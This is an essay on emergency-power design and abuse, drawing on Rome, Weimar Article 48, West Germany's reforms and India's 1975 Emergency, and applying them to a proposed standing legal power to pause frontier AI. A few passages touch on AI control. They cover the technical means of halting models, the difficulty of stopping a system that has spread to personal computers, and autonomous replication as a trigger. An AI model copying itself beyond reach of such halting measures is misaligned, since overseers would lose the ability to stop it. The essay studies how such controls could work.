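# Abuse of emergency powers and the case for a standing legal power to pause AI development

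## What an emergency power is and what a standing power to pause AI would be

An emergency power is a legal power to do what ordinary law forbids or reserves for others, available only in a declared or defined crisis. Examples are a minister's power to requisition lorries during a flood and a president's power to rule by decree during an uprising. In many countries the government must first declare a state of emergency, the legal condition during which it may use such powers. Most democratic constitutions provide for this. According to *Emergency Powers in Constitutions*, a summary from International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that advises on constitution-building, the provisions may let a government suspend certain rights, concentrate decisions in the central executive and even delay elections in order to restore normality. The danger is that a ruler could use these powers to stay in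 office.

A pause power would be legal authority to order a temporary halt to the training, release or operation of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which a small number of developers build. It would be a standing power if a legislature enacted it in advance, for use whenever its conditions are met. Such a power became a practical question in the summer of 2026. In June, the US government acted against Anthropic's models without a law written for the purpose. In July, days after OpenAI disclosed what it called an "unprecedented" cyber incident involving its own systems, members of Congress unveiled a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security order AI firms to slow or shut down models (POLITICO, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026).

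### The six parts of an emergency power

Almost any emergency power, ancient or modern, has the same parts. *Emergency Powers* (Bulmer, 2018), a primer for people drafting constitutions, divides the subject in a similar way.

1. The trigger: the event or finding that must exist before anyone may lawfully use the power.
2. The declaring authority: the person or body that decides whether the trigger exists.
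3. The permitted measures: what the holder may do that ordinary law would forbid.
4. The duration: how long the power lasts, and who may renew it.
5. The checks: what the legislature and the courts can do in the meantime, such as refusing approval, ending the emergency or setting an order aside.
6. The return to normal law: what becomes of the orders, and of the people and institutions they touched, once the emergency is over.

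*State of Emergency* (ConstitutionMaking.org, 2011) looked at 522 constitutions with emergency provisions and found that about half either required nobody's approval for a declaration of emergency or did not say whose approval was needed. Another 27% required the consent of the first chamber of the legislature, and 15% required the consent of both chambers. In 6%, the cabinet approved the declaration, which is hardly a check on the executive.

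The Roman Republic filled in all six, mostly by custom. The state appointed a dictator to deal with one problem, and *The Roman Dictatorship* (Devereaux, 2022) describes how the office worked. The trigger was a specific task, the *causa*. This was usually a military campaign, but it could be as modest as presiding over an election while the consuls, the two annually elected heads of government, were away. The Senate advised the consuls to appoint a dictator. One of them then named anyone except himself, so the man who declared the emergency never gained the power himself.

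The dictator commanded the army and outranked every other magistrate in matters within his task. He could not make laws on his own authority, and he had no control over the tribunes of the plebs, whose job was to protect the common people. His term ended after six months or when he had finished the task, whichever came first. Cincinnatus, later held up as the model dictator, resigned after fifteen days in 458 BC. Because the other magistrates stayed in office and ordinary government continued throughout, the return to normal law required few formal steps.

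Devereaux counts about 85 of these dictatorships between 501 and 202 BC, and none of the dictators seized the state. He attributes this to their lack of means. The army was a militia of citizens, who would have had to help abolish the assemblies they voted in, and six months was too short a time to win the soldiers' personal loyalty. Dictators could also gain political credit by resigning early.

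Mark Wilson, whose history of the Roman dictatorship is the subject of the Bryn Mawr Classical Review's *Dictator* (2022), doubts that the six-month limit was ever a general rule. Ancient writers report it for the first dictators, but some later ones stayed longer, and Wilson thinks the real limit was the custom of resigning once the task was complete. In the 66 cases he could examine, only one dictator tried to stay in power beyond his mandate. Most of the evidence is literary and the ancient accounts often contradict one another, so both numbers are approximate. Still, if Wilson is right, a modern statute that copies the six-month limit copies the part of the Roman design that did the least to limit dictators' time in power.

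The custom lapsed during the roughly 120 years in which Rome had no dictator. In 82 BC the general Sulla, who had taken Rome by force, had an assembly make him dictator with no end date so that he could reform the constitution. No earlier dictator had been appointed for that purpose. Sulla eventually resigned, but Julius Caesar, the next man to revive the title, became dictator "in perpetuity" in 44 BC, shortly before his assassination. Devereaux regards this later dictatorship as a new office under an old name. The trigger, the method of appointment and the duration had all changed.

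### Restoring an order and replacing it

The German jurist Carl Schmitt supplied the vocabulary for that change. In *Dictatorship*, Schmitt (1926) defined dictatorship as the exercise of state power free of legal constraints to overcome an abnormal situation, in particular war or civil unrest. The definition presupposes a normal state of affairs, which the dictator either restores or brings about. In a commissarial dictatorship, the constitution provides for the appointment of a dictator to restore the normal state, and he stays essentially within the existing order however wide his powers are. A sovereign dictatorship replaces the old order with a new one. Schmitt's usual example is a national assembly that governs after a revolution, when the old constitution is gone and the next is not yet in force, as in France in 1848 and Germany in 1919. A revolutionary party can also exercise sovereign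 dictatorship when it claims to act for the people's true will and decides for itself when the transition has ended.

After 1933 Schmitt sided with the Nazis and defended Hitler's killing of political opponents, and scholars still dispute how far his earlier theory led him there (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Carl Schmitt*). His distinction is still useful because it makes us ask what will exist when the emergency ends. Its weak point is the boundary it draws. In 1926 Schmitt held that only a provisional dictatorship is conceivable while a constitution is in effect, and he wrote this in a country whose president already had very wide emergency powers under Article 48 of the Weimar constitution. But a ruler can keep a constitution formally in effect while using its emergency clause to deprive it of real force, and a lawyer who checks only whether the ruler's appointment was valid will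 miss this.

He also claimed that nobody can legislate for emergencies in advance. He argued that no one can foresee what form a crisis will take or what means it will demand, so the law can at most name the person who decides. If he is right, careful wording of a trigger is wasted effort, and all that matters in a pause power is who holds it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a legislature can set conditions for declaring an emergency and limits on the means. It adds that in many Western democracies nobody seems able to suspend the law altogether, yet it would be implausible to conclude that these countries have no legal order. The reply seems stronger, because a trigger does not have to predict the crisis in detail. It can require a certain kind of finding, by a certain body, on evidence that a court can later examine.

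### Three orders that go by the name of a pause

The word "pause" can refer to orders of very different scope, and to either the power to stop AI development or the use of that power. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI development on demand an "Off Switch", and the decision to use it a "Halt". Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that expects catastrophe on the present course and wants a halt. A legislature that thinks them alarmist could still create the legal part of the switch without using it.

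The narrowest order suspends a deployed model, one that the public or business customers already use. It binds the company that runs the model and perhaps the cloud provider that hosts it, and customers lose the service. It might last days or weeks, until the company fixes the fault or the government withdraws its finding. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would authorise orders of this type but sets no date for them to lapse.

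A model can be suspended while it runs on machines that somebody can identify. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, consider it relatively straightforward to shut down a system confined to data centres. They are unsure that any method would work on one that has spread to personal computers, and the options they list for research include cutting off parts of the electrical grid. The same difficulty arises when a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run it, are already public, because there is no single company to order to stop. An order that at first binds one firm could therefore grow into measures that affect everybody.

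Stopping a training run differs because the model is unfinished and has usually harmed no one, so the trigger for the order has to rest on a forecast. The order binds the developer and, where another company owns the chips, the data-centre operator. Developers save copies as training proceeds, so a stopped run can resume, and the order might last some weeks or months while evaluators test the partly trained model. One possible trigger is a limit on the computing power used in training, which Barnett and colleagues say regulators could define with no technical obstacle. Another is a measurable ability such as autonomous replication, a model's capacity to copy itself and keep running without help. That is closer to what people fear, but they say it still needs significant work. They also distinguish training from inference (running a finished model) and from post-training (further adjustment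 after the main run). An order against training alone would leave an existing dangerous model running.

A moratorium bans everyone from a whole class of AI development, such as all training above a certain scale. It binds every developer within the government's reach, including firms that have done nothing wrong and firms that do not exist yet. It also binds data-centre operators and possibly chipmakers, and it may bind individuals. Barnett and colleagues list measures that include banning certain lines of algorithmic research, monitoring researchers' computers, and tracking the location and affiliation of key researchers. Developers abroad could carry on unless their own governments joined in, which is why the institute's plans are international.

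The timescale is different too. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, would prevent the development of superintelligent AI for two decades. Barnett and Scher would keep a halt in place until the field has justified confidence that it can resume safely, which they accept could require decades of research. They would begin with a short-term pause, used partly to plan the long moratorium. None of these plans is a finished design. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* concedes that its measures would significantly expand governmental authority over AI, and its authors described the ideas as "relatively nascent" when the institute published it.

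Schmitt's question about the normal state of affairs distinguishes these orders rather well. When a government lifts the suspension of a model, the service comes back, and when it lets a training run resume, the developer picks up where it stopped. Lifting a twenty-year moratorium cannot restore the earlier conditions, because the industry, the chips and the state of knowledge will all have changed. Such a moratorium is closer to permanent regulation than to an emergency measure, though it is not a sovereign dictatorship, because the constitution remains in force. A legislature that wants one therefore has reason to pass it as an ordinary law, after an ordinary debate, instead of letting an official impose it under an emergency clause.

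### The argument from precedent

The historical case against a pause power can be put in a few premises.

1. Governments have abused crisis powers, sometimes in order to entrench themselves, which means making themselves harder to remove by election, court or legislature.
2. A power to pause AI is a crisis power.
3. A government that holds it will therefore probably abuse it, unless something restrains that government.
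4. The known restraints, chiefly expiry dates, votes in the legislature and review by courts, either work or do not.

If none of the restraints work, the argument is a reason not to have the power at all. If some do, a legislature should enact the power only with those restraints attached.

Few people would deny premise 1 outright, and there is statistical support for it. In *Emergencies*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022) studied how states with different emergency constitutions fare after natural disasters. Their most plausible explanation for an unexpected result was that governments use disasters as a pretext to enlarge their power. They also report that the easier it is to declare an emergency, the greater the damage to basic human rights. But supporting the "probably" in premise 3 requires some idea of how often holders of such powers abuse them, which a list of bad cases doesn't provide.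 Rome's dictators gave up their power for three centuries, which shows that the rate can be very low where the office gives its holder little means of seizing the state.

Premise 2 is true by definition but may still be misleading. The emergency powers with the worst reputation let a government close newspapers, ban meetings and lock up opponents. An order to switch off a model does none of that directly, and a president could not use it to cancel an election. He could use it to punish a company that had offended him or to help a friendlier competitor. That would be abuse, but it would not entrench him in power. A moratorium that came with surveillance of researchers would be closer to the older emergency powers. Barnett and Scher, who advocate a moratorium, rate the risk of a bad lock-in, such as a stable global authoritarian regime, as "Mid" under their preferred plan, and the risks of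 loss of control, misuse and war as low.

The argument also leaves out what a government without such a power would do in a crisis. It would probably act anyway, as the US government did in June 2026 without a dedicated pause law. The restraints in premise 4 therefore have to be compared with those that bind an official who improvises under a statute written for something else.

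## Article 48 of the Weimar constitution, 1919 to 1933

Germany became a republic in November 1918, when the monarchy fell at the end of the First World War. An elected assembly met in Weimar and adopted a constitution the next summer. Voters elected a parliament, the Reichstag, and separately a president with a seven-year term. Article 48 gave the president emergency powers. Friedrich Ebert, a Social Democrat and the first president, used them against uprisings and hyperinflation, and the republic survived. The article was still unamended when his successor, the retired field marshal Paul von Hindenburg, used it from 1930 to issue decrees in place of laws passed by the Reichstag, and in February 1933 to suspend civil liberties for Hitler's government.

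### What the constitution allowed

Article 48 let the president use emergency powers when public order and security were "seriously disturbed or endangered" (*The Weimar Constitution (August 11, 1919)*, translated in German History in Documents and Images). He judged for himself whether this condition was met, and he could act before any disorder broke out because danger was enough. He needed no vote beforehand, but the chancellor or a minister had to countersign every decree and so took responsibility for it to the Reichstag.

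He could then take the measures necessary to restore order, with troops if need be. He could also suspend seven basic rights, wholly or in part:

- personal liberty, including a prisoner's right to learn within a day who had ordered the arrest and why (Article 114)
- the inviolability of the home (Article 115)
- the secrecy of letters, telegrams and telephone calls (Article 117)
- freedom of expression and the ban on censorship (Article 118)
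- peaceful assembly (Article 123)
- the right to form associations (Article 124)
- property (Article 153)

Article 48 did not let the president suspend the right to vote, so an election could go ahead during an emergency. But an opposition party needs nearly all the rights he could suspend to campaign.

A separate paragraph of the article also let the president use troops to compel a federal state (*Land*) to comply if it failed in its duties under national law.

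Article 48 let the president suspend rights only "temporarily", but it set no number of days, and his other measures could run indefinitely. The main check applied after he had acted. He had to inform the Reichstag immediately of any measure he took, and revoke it if a simple majority demanded this.

Article 48 ended with the sentence "An Imperial statute shall provide the details" (translation from the Constitute Project, an online collection of constitutions). The Reichstag never passed that statute, which could have settled whether an economic crisis counted as a danger to public order, whether a decree could take the place of a law, and when a decree lapsed. Presidents and chancellors instead settled these questions through practice, usually in their own favour.

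The flaw that did most to disable the check was in Article 25, which let the president dissolve the Reichstag, "but only once upon the same ground". An election had to follow within sixty days and the new Reichstag had to meet within another thirty, so for up to three months there might be no Reichstag to demand that a decree be revoked. A standing committee guarded parliament's rights in the interval, with the powers of an investigating committee. It could take evidence and call for official records but could not revoke a decree. The "same ground" limit gave little protection because the president stated the ground himself.

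The remaining remedies were harder to use. The Reichstag could vote by a two-thirds majority to ask the people to remove the president, but if they refused, he counted as re-elected and the Reichstag was dissolved. It could also accuse him before a court of violating the constitution, but only with the majority needed to amend it. Countersignature was also a weak control, because the president appointed and dismissed the chancellor. The Reichstag could force a chancellor out by a vote of no confidence, but the president could respond to that, too, by dissolving the Reichstag.

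### Ebert's emergencies

Historians commonly count 136 uses of Article 48 by Ebert between 1919 and his death in 1925. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Article 48* counts 63 of them in 1923 and 1924, and notes that he gave the powers back each time. The number of uses is a poor guide to abuse, because Hindenburg's governments issued fewer decrees between 1930 and 1932 but did far more damage to parliament with them. Ebert acted in agreement with the cabinet and the Reichstag, which could have revoked his measures but generally did not want to.

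Some of Ebert's decrees answered a plain threat to the state. Right-wing terrorists murdered the politician Matthias Erzberger in August 1921 and the foreign minister, Walther Rathenau, in June 1922. German History in Documents and Images records that Ebert issued a decree to protect the republic after each murder. The second decree covered the gap until the Reichstag could pass an ordinary statute on the same subject, which it did within a month, by 303 votes to 102. The statute had an expiry date.

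The worst period was the autumn of 1923, when France and Belgium were occupying the Ruhr, the currency was worthless, and the Communists were preparing a rising. Ebert sent troops into Saxony and Thuringia, where Communists had joined governments led by Social Democrats. When Hitler attempted a coup in Munich that November, Ebert gave executive power throughout the country to the army's commander, General Hans von Seeckt, whose politics were anti-republican. Seeckt gave up this power early in 1924. The republic probably would not have survived those months without some emergency power of this kind.

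The Reichstag also used enabling acts that year, which are statutes that lend the government parliament's power to make rules. The act of 13 October 1923 let Gustav Stresemann's cabinet take the financial, economic and social measures it thought necessary and urgent. It was to lapse if the government or its party make-up changed (Schneider, 1953, *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933*). It lapsed in November, when the Social Democrats left the coalition, and the Reichstag passed another in December for the next cabinet. The historian Stibbe traces these acts to the war, which had persuaded the centrist parties that a temporary dictatorship on parliament's terms was better than giving the generals full powers. They saw it as a way to protect democracy.

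Ebert's uses of Article 48 also set precedents. In October 1922 he issued a decree under it against speculation in foreign currency, although there were no riots over exchange rates. After that, a chancellor could plausibly describe a budget problem as a danger to public order. The intervention in Saxony showed that a president could also use the article against an elected state government.

### July 1930

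In March 1930 the last government with a parliamentary majority broke up over unemployment insurance. Hindenburg appointed Heinrich Brüning of the Catholic Centre Party as chancellor. Brüning lacked a majority and signalled that he might govern without one. In July, a bill to cover the budget deficit, partly with higher taxes, tested whether he would. *July 1930*, a chronology by Weimarer Republik e.V. drawn from standard histories, lists the steps and votes.

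1. On 16 July the Reichstag rejected the bill by 256 votes to 193.
2. The same day Hindenburg issued a modified version of it as an emergency decree under Article 48.
3. On 18 July the Reichstag voted, on a Social Democratic motion, to annul the decree. The vote was 236 to 221.
4. Brüning got Hindenburg to dissolve the Reichstag immediately.
5. On 26 July, with no Reichstag sitting, the government issued the measures again in a new decree, with further changes.

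Until then no chancellor had used Article 48 to enact a bill that the Reichstag had just voted down. The government formally respected the Reichstag's right to revoke decrees. The Reich Chancellery's files for that month, as listed on the German archives portal Archivportal-D, include the repeal of the decrees of 16 July. But Article 48 did not forbid the president to issue much the same decree again, and only a sitting Reichstag could revoke the new one. The next Reichstag did not meet until 13 October, 87 days after the dissolution, and until then the standing committee could only ask questions.

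The same files contain a legal opinion by Carl Schmitt on whether the president could issue decrees in place of finance laws. Schmitt, who had earlier distinguished between restoring an order and replacing it, concluded that the president could. The missing statute would have been the natural place to answer this question, and without it the government could ask a professor who was likely to agree with it.

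In the election of 14 September, the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107, and the Communists gained as well. In December Hindenburg signed another set of austerity decrees. The Social Democrats disliked much of their content, though they had negotiated some concessions, such as exempting the unemployed from health insurance contributions. On 6 December they voted against repeal because, as Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *December 1930* notes, an attempt at repeal could have led to another dissolution. A new election would probably have helped the Nazis again.

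The Reichstag kept its constitutional right to revoke decrees, but the deputies most likely to use it had good reason not to, because revoking a decree risked their own seats and perhaps the republic. The Social Democrats' bargain gave them influence over what went into the decrees, but it also moved the bargaining out of the Reichstag.

### Decrees in the place of laws

The yearly counts show how far the change went.

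| Year | Days the Reichstag sat | Laws the Reichstag passed | Emergency decrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 94 | 98 | 5 |
| 1931 | 41 | 34 | 42 or 44 |
| 1932 | 13 | 5 | 60 |

Schneider gives 42 decrees for 1931, while another widely used count gives 44 and a three-year total of 109. The difference does not affect the trend. The counts are crude, since one decree could rewrite half the budget and some laws were trivial. They may understate the shift, because many decrees authorised the cabinet to issue further rules, and some let it amend the decree it was supposed to carry out.

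Hindenburg dismissed Brüning at the end of May 1932 and appointed Franz von Papen, who had almost no support in the Reichstag. In September, the Reichstag elected that July was about to revoke one of Papen's economic decrees. Hindenburg dissolved it, giving as his reason the danger that it would demand the revocation. Hermann Göring, the Nazi who presided over the sitting, ignored the order long enough to hold a vote of no confidence, which Papen lost by 512 to 42. The government treated the vote as void and stayed in office. In 1930 Hindenburg had waited until the Reichstag used its right to revoke a decree before dissolving it, but now he openly dissolved it because he expected it to use that right. The rule against dissolving twice on the same ground did not prevent this, because a different decree was involved.

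### Prussia against the Reich

Prussia was the largest state, with about three-fifths of Germany's people and its own large police force. Otto Braun, a Social Democrat, had led it for most of the republic's life. His coalition lost its majority in April 1932, but no other party could form a government, so he stayed on as a caretaker. On 17 July a Nazi march through a working-class district of Altona, near Hamburg, ended in gunfire, and 18 people died. Three days later Hindenburg signed a decree that made Papen commissioner for Prussia. Papen removed Braun and his ministers and put Berlin and the surrounding province under military rule.

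The decree relied on both of the main powers in Article 48, to compel a state that had failed in its duties and to restore public order. Prussia sued in the State Court, which heard disputes between the states and the national government, and asked it to suspend the decree while the case was pending. The court refused on 25 July. Papen therefore had three months to replace senior police officers and officials before the court ruled on the case.

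On 25 October the court rejected the government's claim that Prussia had failed in its duties. But it accepted that public order was in danger, and left the choice of measures largely to the president's discretion. On this basis the commissioner could temporarily take over the ministers' powers. The ministers kept the right to represent Prussia in the Reichsrat, the chamber in which the states took part in national legislation, and in dealings with the Reichstag and the other states. Braun's cabinet remained the lawful government of Prussia but no longer ran the state.

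Lawyers call it deference when a court accepts the government's judgment on a question instead of deciding it afresh. There was a case for deference here, since the street violence in the summer of 1932 was real and judges were badly placed to say how many policemen would contain it. But the court could ask whether removing a whole state government was a response to a street battle without making that estimate. Papen had wanted to remove the Social Democrats from power in Prussia for reasons that had little to do with the battle in Altona.

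The part of the ruling that Prussia won lasted barely three months. According to Schneider, Hitler found Braun's delegates sitting in the Reichsrat on his first visit there as chancellor, on 2 February 1933, and demanded an immediate change. On 6 February Hindenburg signed a new decree that took away the powers the court had left to Braun's ministers. The ministers sued again the next day. On 16 February the interior minister refused to admit their delegates, and only Bavaria and Baden protested. The ministers resigned in March and nobody pursued the case. Hindenburg had signed the decrees against Braun, and as president he was also responsible under the constitution for executing the court's judgments.

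### From the Reichstag Fire Decree to the Enabling Act

Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933 under his ordinary power to choose the head of government, and dissolved the Reichstag two days later. On the night of 27 February, six days before the election, fire gutted the Reichstag building, and the government declared it the start of a Communist revolution. The next day Hindenburg used Article 48 to sign the Decree for the Protection of People and State, known as the Reichstag Fire Decree. It suspended all seven rights that the article allowed the president to suspend, until further notice, and the police used it to arrest Communists and other opponents in large numbers. Nobody could demand its revocation while the Reichstag was dissolved, and Hitler's coalition held a majority in the new Reichstag elected on 5 March.

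A second provision let the national government take over a state's powers if the state did not do enough to restore order. In early March the cabinet used it to put commissioners in charge of the states that the Nazis did not yet control, including Bavaria and Saxony. The cabinet followed the model of Papen's action against Prussia, but did not wait for a street battle as he had.

Unlike the decrees issued under Article 48, the Enabling Act of 24 March 1933 was a constitutional amendment. It was passed under Article 76, which required two-thirds of all Reichstag members to be present and two-thirds of those present to agree. The Reichstag, not the president, granted the power, which was much broader than the power under Article 48. The cabinet could pass laws, including laws that departed from the constitution. It could also adopt the budget, borrow money and approve treaties without the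 Reichstag, and the chancellor signed the laws himself.

Article 48 nevertheless helped to produce the majority. The Reichstag had 647 elected members, but the government kept out the 81 Communists, most of whom were under arrest. Schneider records that 538 members voted, 444 for the bill and 94, all Social Democrats, against. The 444 votes would have been just over two-thirds even if every absent member had attended and voted no. But the empty seats weakened the Centre Party, which Hitler was courting. In a full house, the bill would have needed 432 votes and would have had only 372 without the Centre's. With 538 voting, it needed only 359, so it would have passed even if the Centre had voted against it.

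The opposition could still have tried to deny the Reichstag a quorum by staying away. The government prevented this by changing the rules of procedure to count members absent without excuse as present. Schneider considers the change a plain breach of the constitution, though the government did not need it. Brownshirts surrounded and filled the building during the sitting. The second reading took roughly three minutes and the third about one.

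Before the vote on the Enabling Act, some Centre politicians had asked for the Fire Decree's limits on civil liberties to be lifted. Brüning later recalled that Hitler and his interior minister, Wilhelm Frick, agreed to this orally and promised a letter. They then falsely assured the party's leader that the letter was already at the Kroll Opera, where the Reichstag was meeting. Schneider thinks Brüning misremembered the exact timing but does not doubt that talks took place. The Fire Decree stayed in force throughout Nazi rule.

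No state objected in the Reichsrat that evening. By then the Nazis controlled every state government, several of them through commissioners appointed under the Fire Decree, while Papen controlled the Prussian government's votes under the decree of 6 February. The amendment therefore depended on three earlier uses of Article 48, although it looked like the free act of two chambers.

The act came with limits, which had helped to reassure the conservative and Catholic parties. Schneider followed each of them up.

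| Limit in the Enabling Act | What became of it |
|---|---|
| The act would lapse if another government replaced the present one | Alfred Hugenberg, leader of the Nazis' junior coalition partner, left in June 1933; lawyers held that the government was the same as long as Hitler led it |
| The cabinet could not abolish the Reichstag | A law of July 1933 banned every party except the Nazis |
| The cabinet could not abolish the Reichsrat | The cabinet abolished it in February 1934, with its own consent |
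| The president's rights would remain | A law of August 1934 merged his office with the chancellor's |
| The act would expire on 1 April 1937 | The Reichstag extended it twice, and Hitler then extended it himself |

The expiry date was a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless it is renewed. An all-Nazi Reichstag renewed the act for four years in January 1937. Two years later, well before the deadline, the Reichstag extended the act again, to 10 May 1943, because deputies from annexed Austria had joined and Hitler wanted his powers confirmed. When that date arrived, he decreed that the government would go on using them, which Schneider compares to Baron Münchhausen pulling himself out of a swamp by his own hair. Hitler said he might ask the Reichstag to confirm this later.

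The 1923 act had a very similar clause about a change of government, which worked because the political conditions were different. In 1923 the Social Democrats could leave the cabinet, and other parties, courts and newspapers would have noticed if Stresemann had kept using the act's powers afterwards. By the summer of 1933, only the government itself could enforce the limits on its power.

Schneider thinks it was illegal to keep the Communists out of the vote on the Enabling Act, but that the mainstream legal opinion of the day would still have accepted the vote because enough members were present. Most leading constitutional lawyers also believed that two-thirds of the Reichstag could change anything, including democracy itself. Schmitt had argued in 1928 that an amendment could not destroy the constitution's identity, but few agreed with him. The appearance of legality mattered in practice.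 Schneider endorses the judgment of Arnold Brecht, the official who had represented Prussia in the Reichsrat, that judges and civil servants would probably have defended the republic against an open coup, but they obeyed a chancellor whose appointment and powers looked lawful.

### Did Article 48 bring down the republic?

Historians have disagreed since the 1950s about the role of Article 48 in the republic's collapse. Werner Conze argued that the parties had failed before Brüning governed by decree. They would not compromise, no stable majority existed, and a budget had to be passed, so in his view Article 48 filled a gap. Karl Dietrich Bracher, whose *Die Auflösung der Weimarer Republik* appeared in 1955, saw the turn to presidential government in 1930 as the first stage of the republic's dissolution. The article gave the president's circle a way to govern without the Social Democrats and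 gave the parties an excuse to leave hard decisions to others. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum calls the article fundamental to Hitler's rise to power.

Bracher's argument is stronger for 1930. The Reichstag annulled the decree that July by fifteen votes, so it would have survived if eight deputies had changed sides. Brüning's government had made no serious attempt to negotiate, and men around Hindenburg had been planning a cabinet without the Social Democrats before the old coalition fell. The Social Democrats' conduct that December also suggests that a deal was possible, since they tolerated decrees they disliked to keep the Nazis out. After the election of July 1932, the Nazis and Communists together held 319 of 608 seats. No majority was possible without one of them, and both wanted to end the republic. By then the gap Conze described was real, though two years of government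 by decree had helped create it.

Other causes would have strained any constitution. More than six million Germans were out of work in January 1933. The army, much of the civil service and the president had never liked the republic. Article 48 also did not make Hitler chancellor, since Hindenburg could have appointed him without it, as he had appointed his earlier chancellors.

The constitution contributed to the disaster mainly by combining powers in the president. Hindenburg could rule by decree, dissolve parliament and choose the chancellor who countersigned his orders. He would have had to accept parliament's vote of 18 July 1930 if he could not dissolve it, and to find a majority afterwards if he could not issue decrees. Ebert had held the same powers and used them with parliament's agreement, so the combination did not make disaster inevitable, but it left very little to stop a president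 who no longer wanted that agreement.

### What West Germany changed in 1949 and 1968

West Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, omitted any general emergency clause, made the presidency largely ceremonial, and sharply restricted the president's power to dissolve the new parliament, the Bundestag. The Bundestag can remove a chancellor only by electing a successor, so hostile parties cannot combine merely to bring down a government. Article 79 puts certain principles, including democracy and the federal system, beyond amendment, which is close to the limit Schmitt had proposed in 1928.

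The Western Allies kept emergency rights to protect their troops in the Federal Republic, which needed its own emergency law to take these rights over. Proposals for such a law caused years of protest by students, trade unions and intellectuals, many of whom had Article 48 in mind. The Bundestag passed the constitutional amendments on 30 May 1968 by 384 votes to 100.

Germany's Basic Law divides emergency powers by type of crisis. The widest powers apply in a state of defence, which requires an armed attack on the country or the immediate threat of one. A budget deficit or a street battle would not qualify. The government must apply, and the Bundestag decides by two-thirds of the votes cast, including at least a majority of its members. The Bundesrat, which represents the states, must consent. If the Bundestag cannot meet in time, a joint committee of members from both chambers can decide,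 again by two-thirds. If an attack has begun and nobody can decide at once, the state of defence counts as declared from the moment the attack began.

Nobody may dissolve the Bundestag during a state of defence, which rules out the manoeuvre of July 1930. If an election falls due, the Bundestag's term is extended until six months after the state of defence ends. The Constitutional Court keeps its functions, and the joint committee cannot amend the Basic Law. The Bundestag and Bundesrat can repeal the committee's laws and end the state of defence at any time, and they must end it once the conditions for it no longer exist. The president cannot legislate by decree at any stage.

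The government has fewer powers to deal with unrest at home. It can direct the states' police, and it can use soldiers against organised, armed rebels if the police are not enough. It must withdraw the soldiers if either chamber demands it, and the president cannot block that demand by dissolving parliament. The amendments also added to the Basic Law a right to resist anyone who tries to abolish the constitutional order, if no other remedy remains.

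Critics had reason to object, because the same amendments allowed secret surveillance of post and telephones, supervised by a committee chosen by parliament, with no recourse to the ordinary courts. After an attack, the joint committee could also legislate for the whole country with only a few dozen members. Germany has never declared a state of defence, so nobody knows how these arrangements would hold up under a government determined to get round them.

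## How rulers have used emergencies to stay in power

Hitler banned every party but his own, which few elected leaders have tried since. Most who used an emergency to stay in power kept holding elections, but they jailed opponents, changed the election rules, or ruled by decree between elections. Indira Gandhi in India and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey changed their countries' constitutions during emergencies. Egypt and El Salvador renewed their emergencies for years, and Hungary's government gave a new reason for its emergency when the first no longer applied. These methods do not always work, and both Gandhi and Hungary's Viktor Orbán lost elections during their own emergencies.

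### India, 1975 to 1977

On 12 June 1975 the Allahabad High Court annulled Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's 1971 election to parliament, ruling on a suit brought by Raj Narain, the socialist she had beaten. The Supreme Court of India's judgment on her appeal, *Indira Nehru Gandhi vs Shri Raj Narain & Anr* (1975), records that the High Court found she had used government officials to further her campaign, a corrupt practice under the election law, and disqualified her for six years. While the appeal was pending, the Supreme Court let her remain prime minister and attend parliament, but not vote there. Protests led by the veteran campaigner Jayaprakash Narayan had been growing for more than a year, and the opposition now demanded that she resign.

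On 25 June 1975 President Fakhruddin Ali Ahmed proclaimed an emergency in India. Article 352 of the constitution allowed this on grounds of war, external aggression or "internal disturbance", and he cited the last. The Press Information Bureau's *The Emergency in India* (2025), an Indian government chronology, notes that the two earlier emergencies both began in wartime. The second, from the 1971 war with Pakistan, was still formally in force. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had asked the president for the new proclamation without consulting her cabinet, which heard about it the next morning.

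By then the police had arrested much of the opposition. Kishan Chand, the lieutenant governor of Delhi, later confirmed that Gandhi had seen and approved every name on that night's list, according to the news site Scroll.in. In 1977 the government that succeeded hers told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, that the police had seized some leaders before anyone issued formal instructions. Gandhi's government detained people mainly under the Maintenance of Internal Security Act (MISA), a 1971 law that allowed preventive detention, or locking people up for what they might do. Within four days of the proclamation, it removed its duty to tell these detainees why it was holding them.

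The home minister told the Lok Sabha (1977) that 34,630 people had been detained under MISA alone. Republic World (2023), drawing on the Shah Commission that investigated the Emergency, puts all arrests and detentions at about 111,000. A presidential order stopped detainees from going to court to enforce their rights to life and liberty, and the Supreme Court upheld this in the 1976 ADM Jabalpur case. Censors read newspapers before publication, and officials graded each paper "friendly", "neutral" or "hostile".

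The judgment against Gandhi still stood, and the Supreme Court was due to hear her appeal on 11 August. On 7 August the government introduced a constitutional amendment in the Lok Sabha. The upper house took it up the next day (Rajya Sabha, 1975), and it came into force on 10 August.

The 39th Amendment inserted Article 329A, which took disputes over the election of a prime minister away from the ordinary courts. Its fourth clause, which dealt with her case, deemed earlier election laws never to have applied to a sitting prime minister's election, kept the election valid whatever a court had ordered, and voided any such order. In the Parliament of India's *Statement of Objects and Reasons* for the bill, the law minister argued that the president was not answerable to a court for his official acts, and that the same reasoning applied to a prime minister's election. The amendment also added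 MISA and the election laws to the Ninth Schedule, a list of statutes shielded from challenge for violating fundamental rights. The minister's statement mentioned coal mines and smuggling as reasons for enlarging the list, but not MISA.

On 7 November the Supreme Court struck down the fourth clause. It held that even a constitutional amendment may not destroy the constitution's basic structure, and that this one did. But parliament had also rewritten the election law retrospectively, so that the acts the High Court had condemned were no longer corrupt practices, and the court upheld Gandhi's election on that basis. It did not accept the argument by Raj Narain's lawyers that a parliament with members in detention could not validly amend the constitution.

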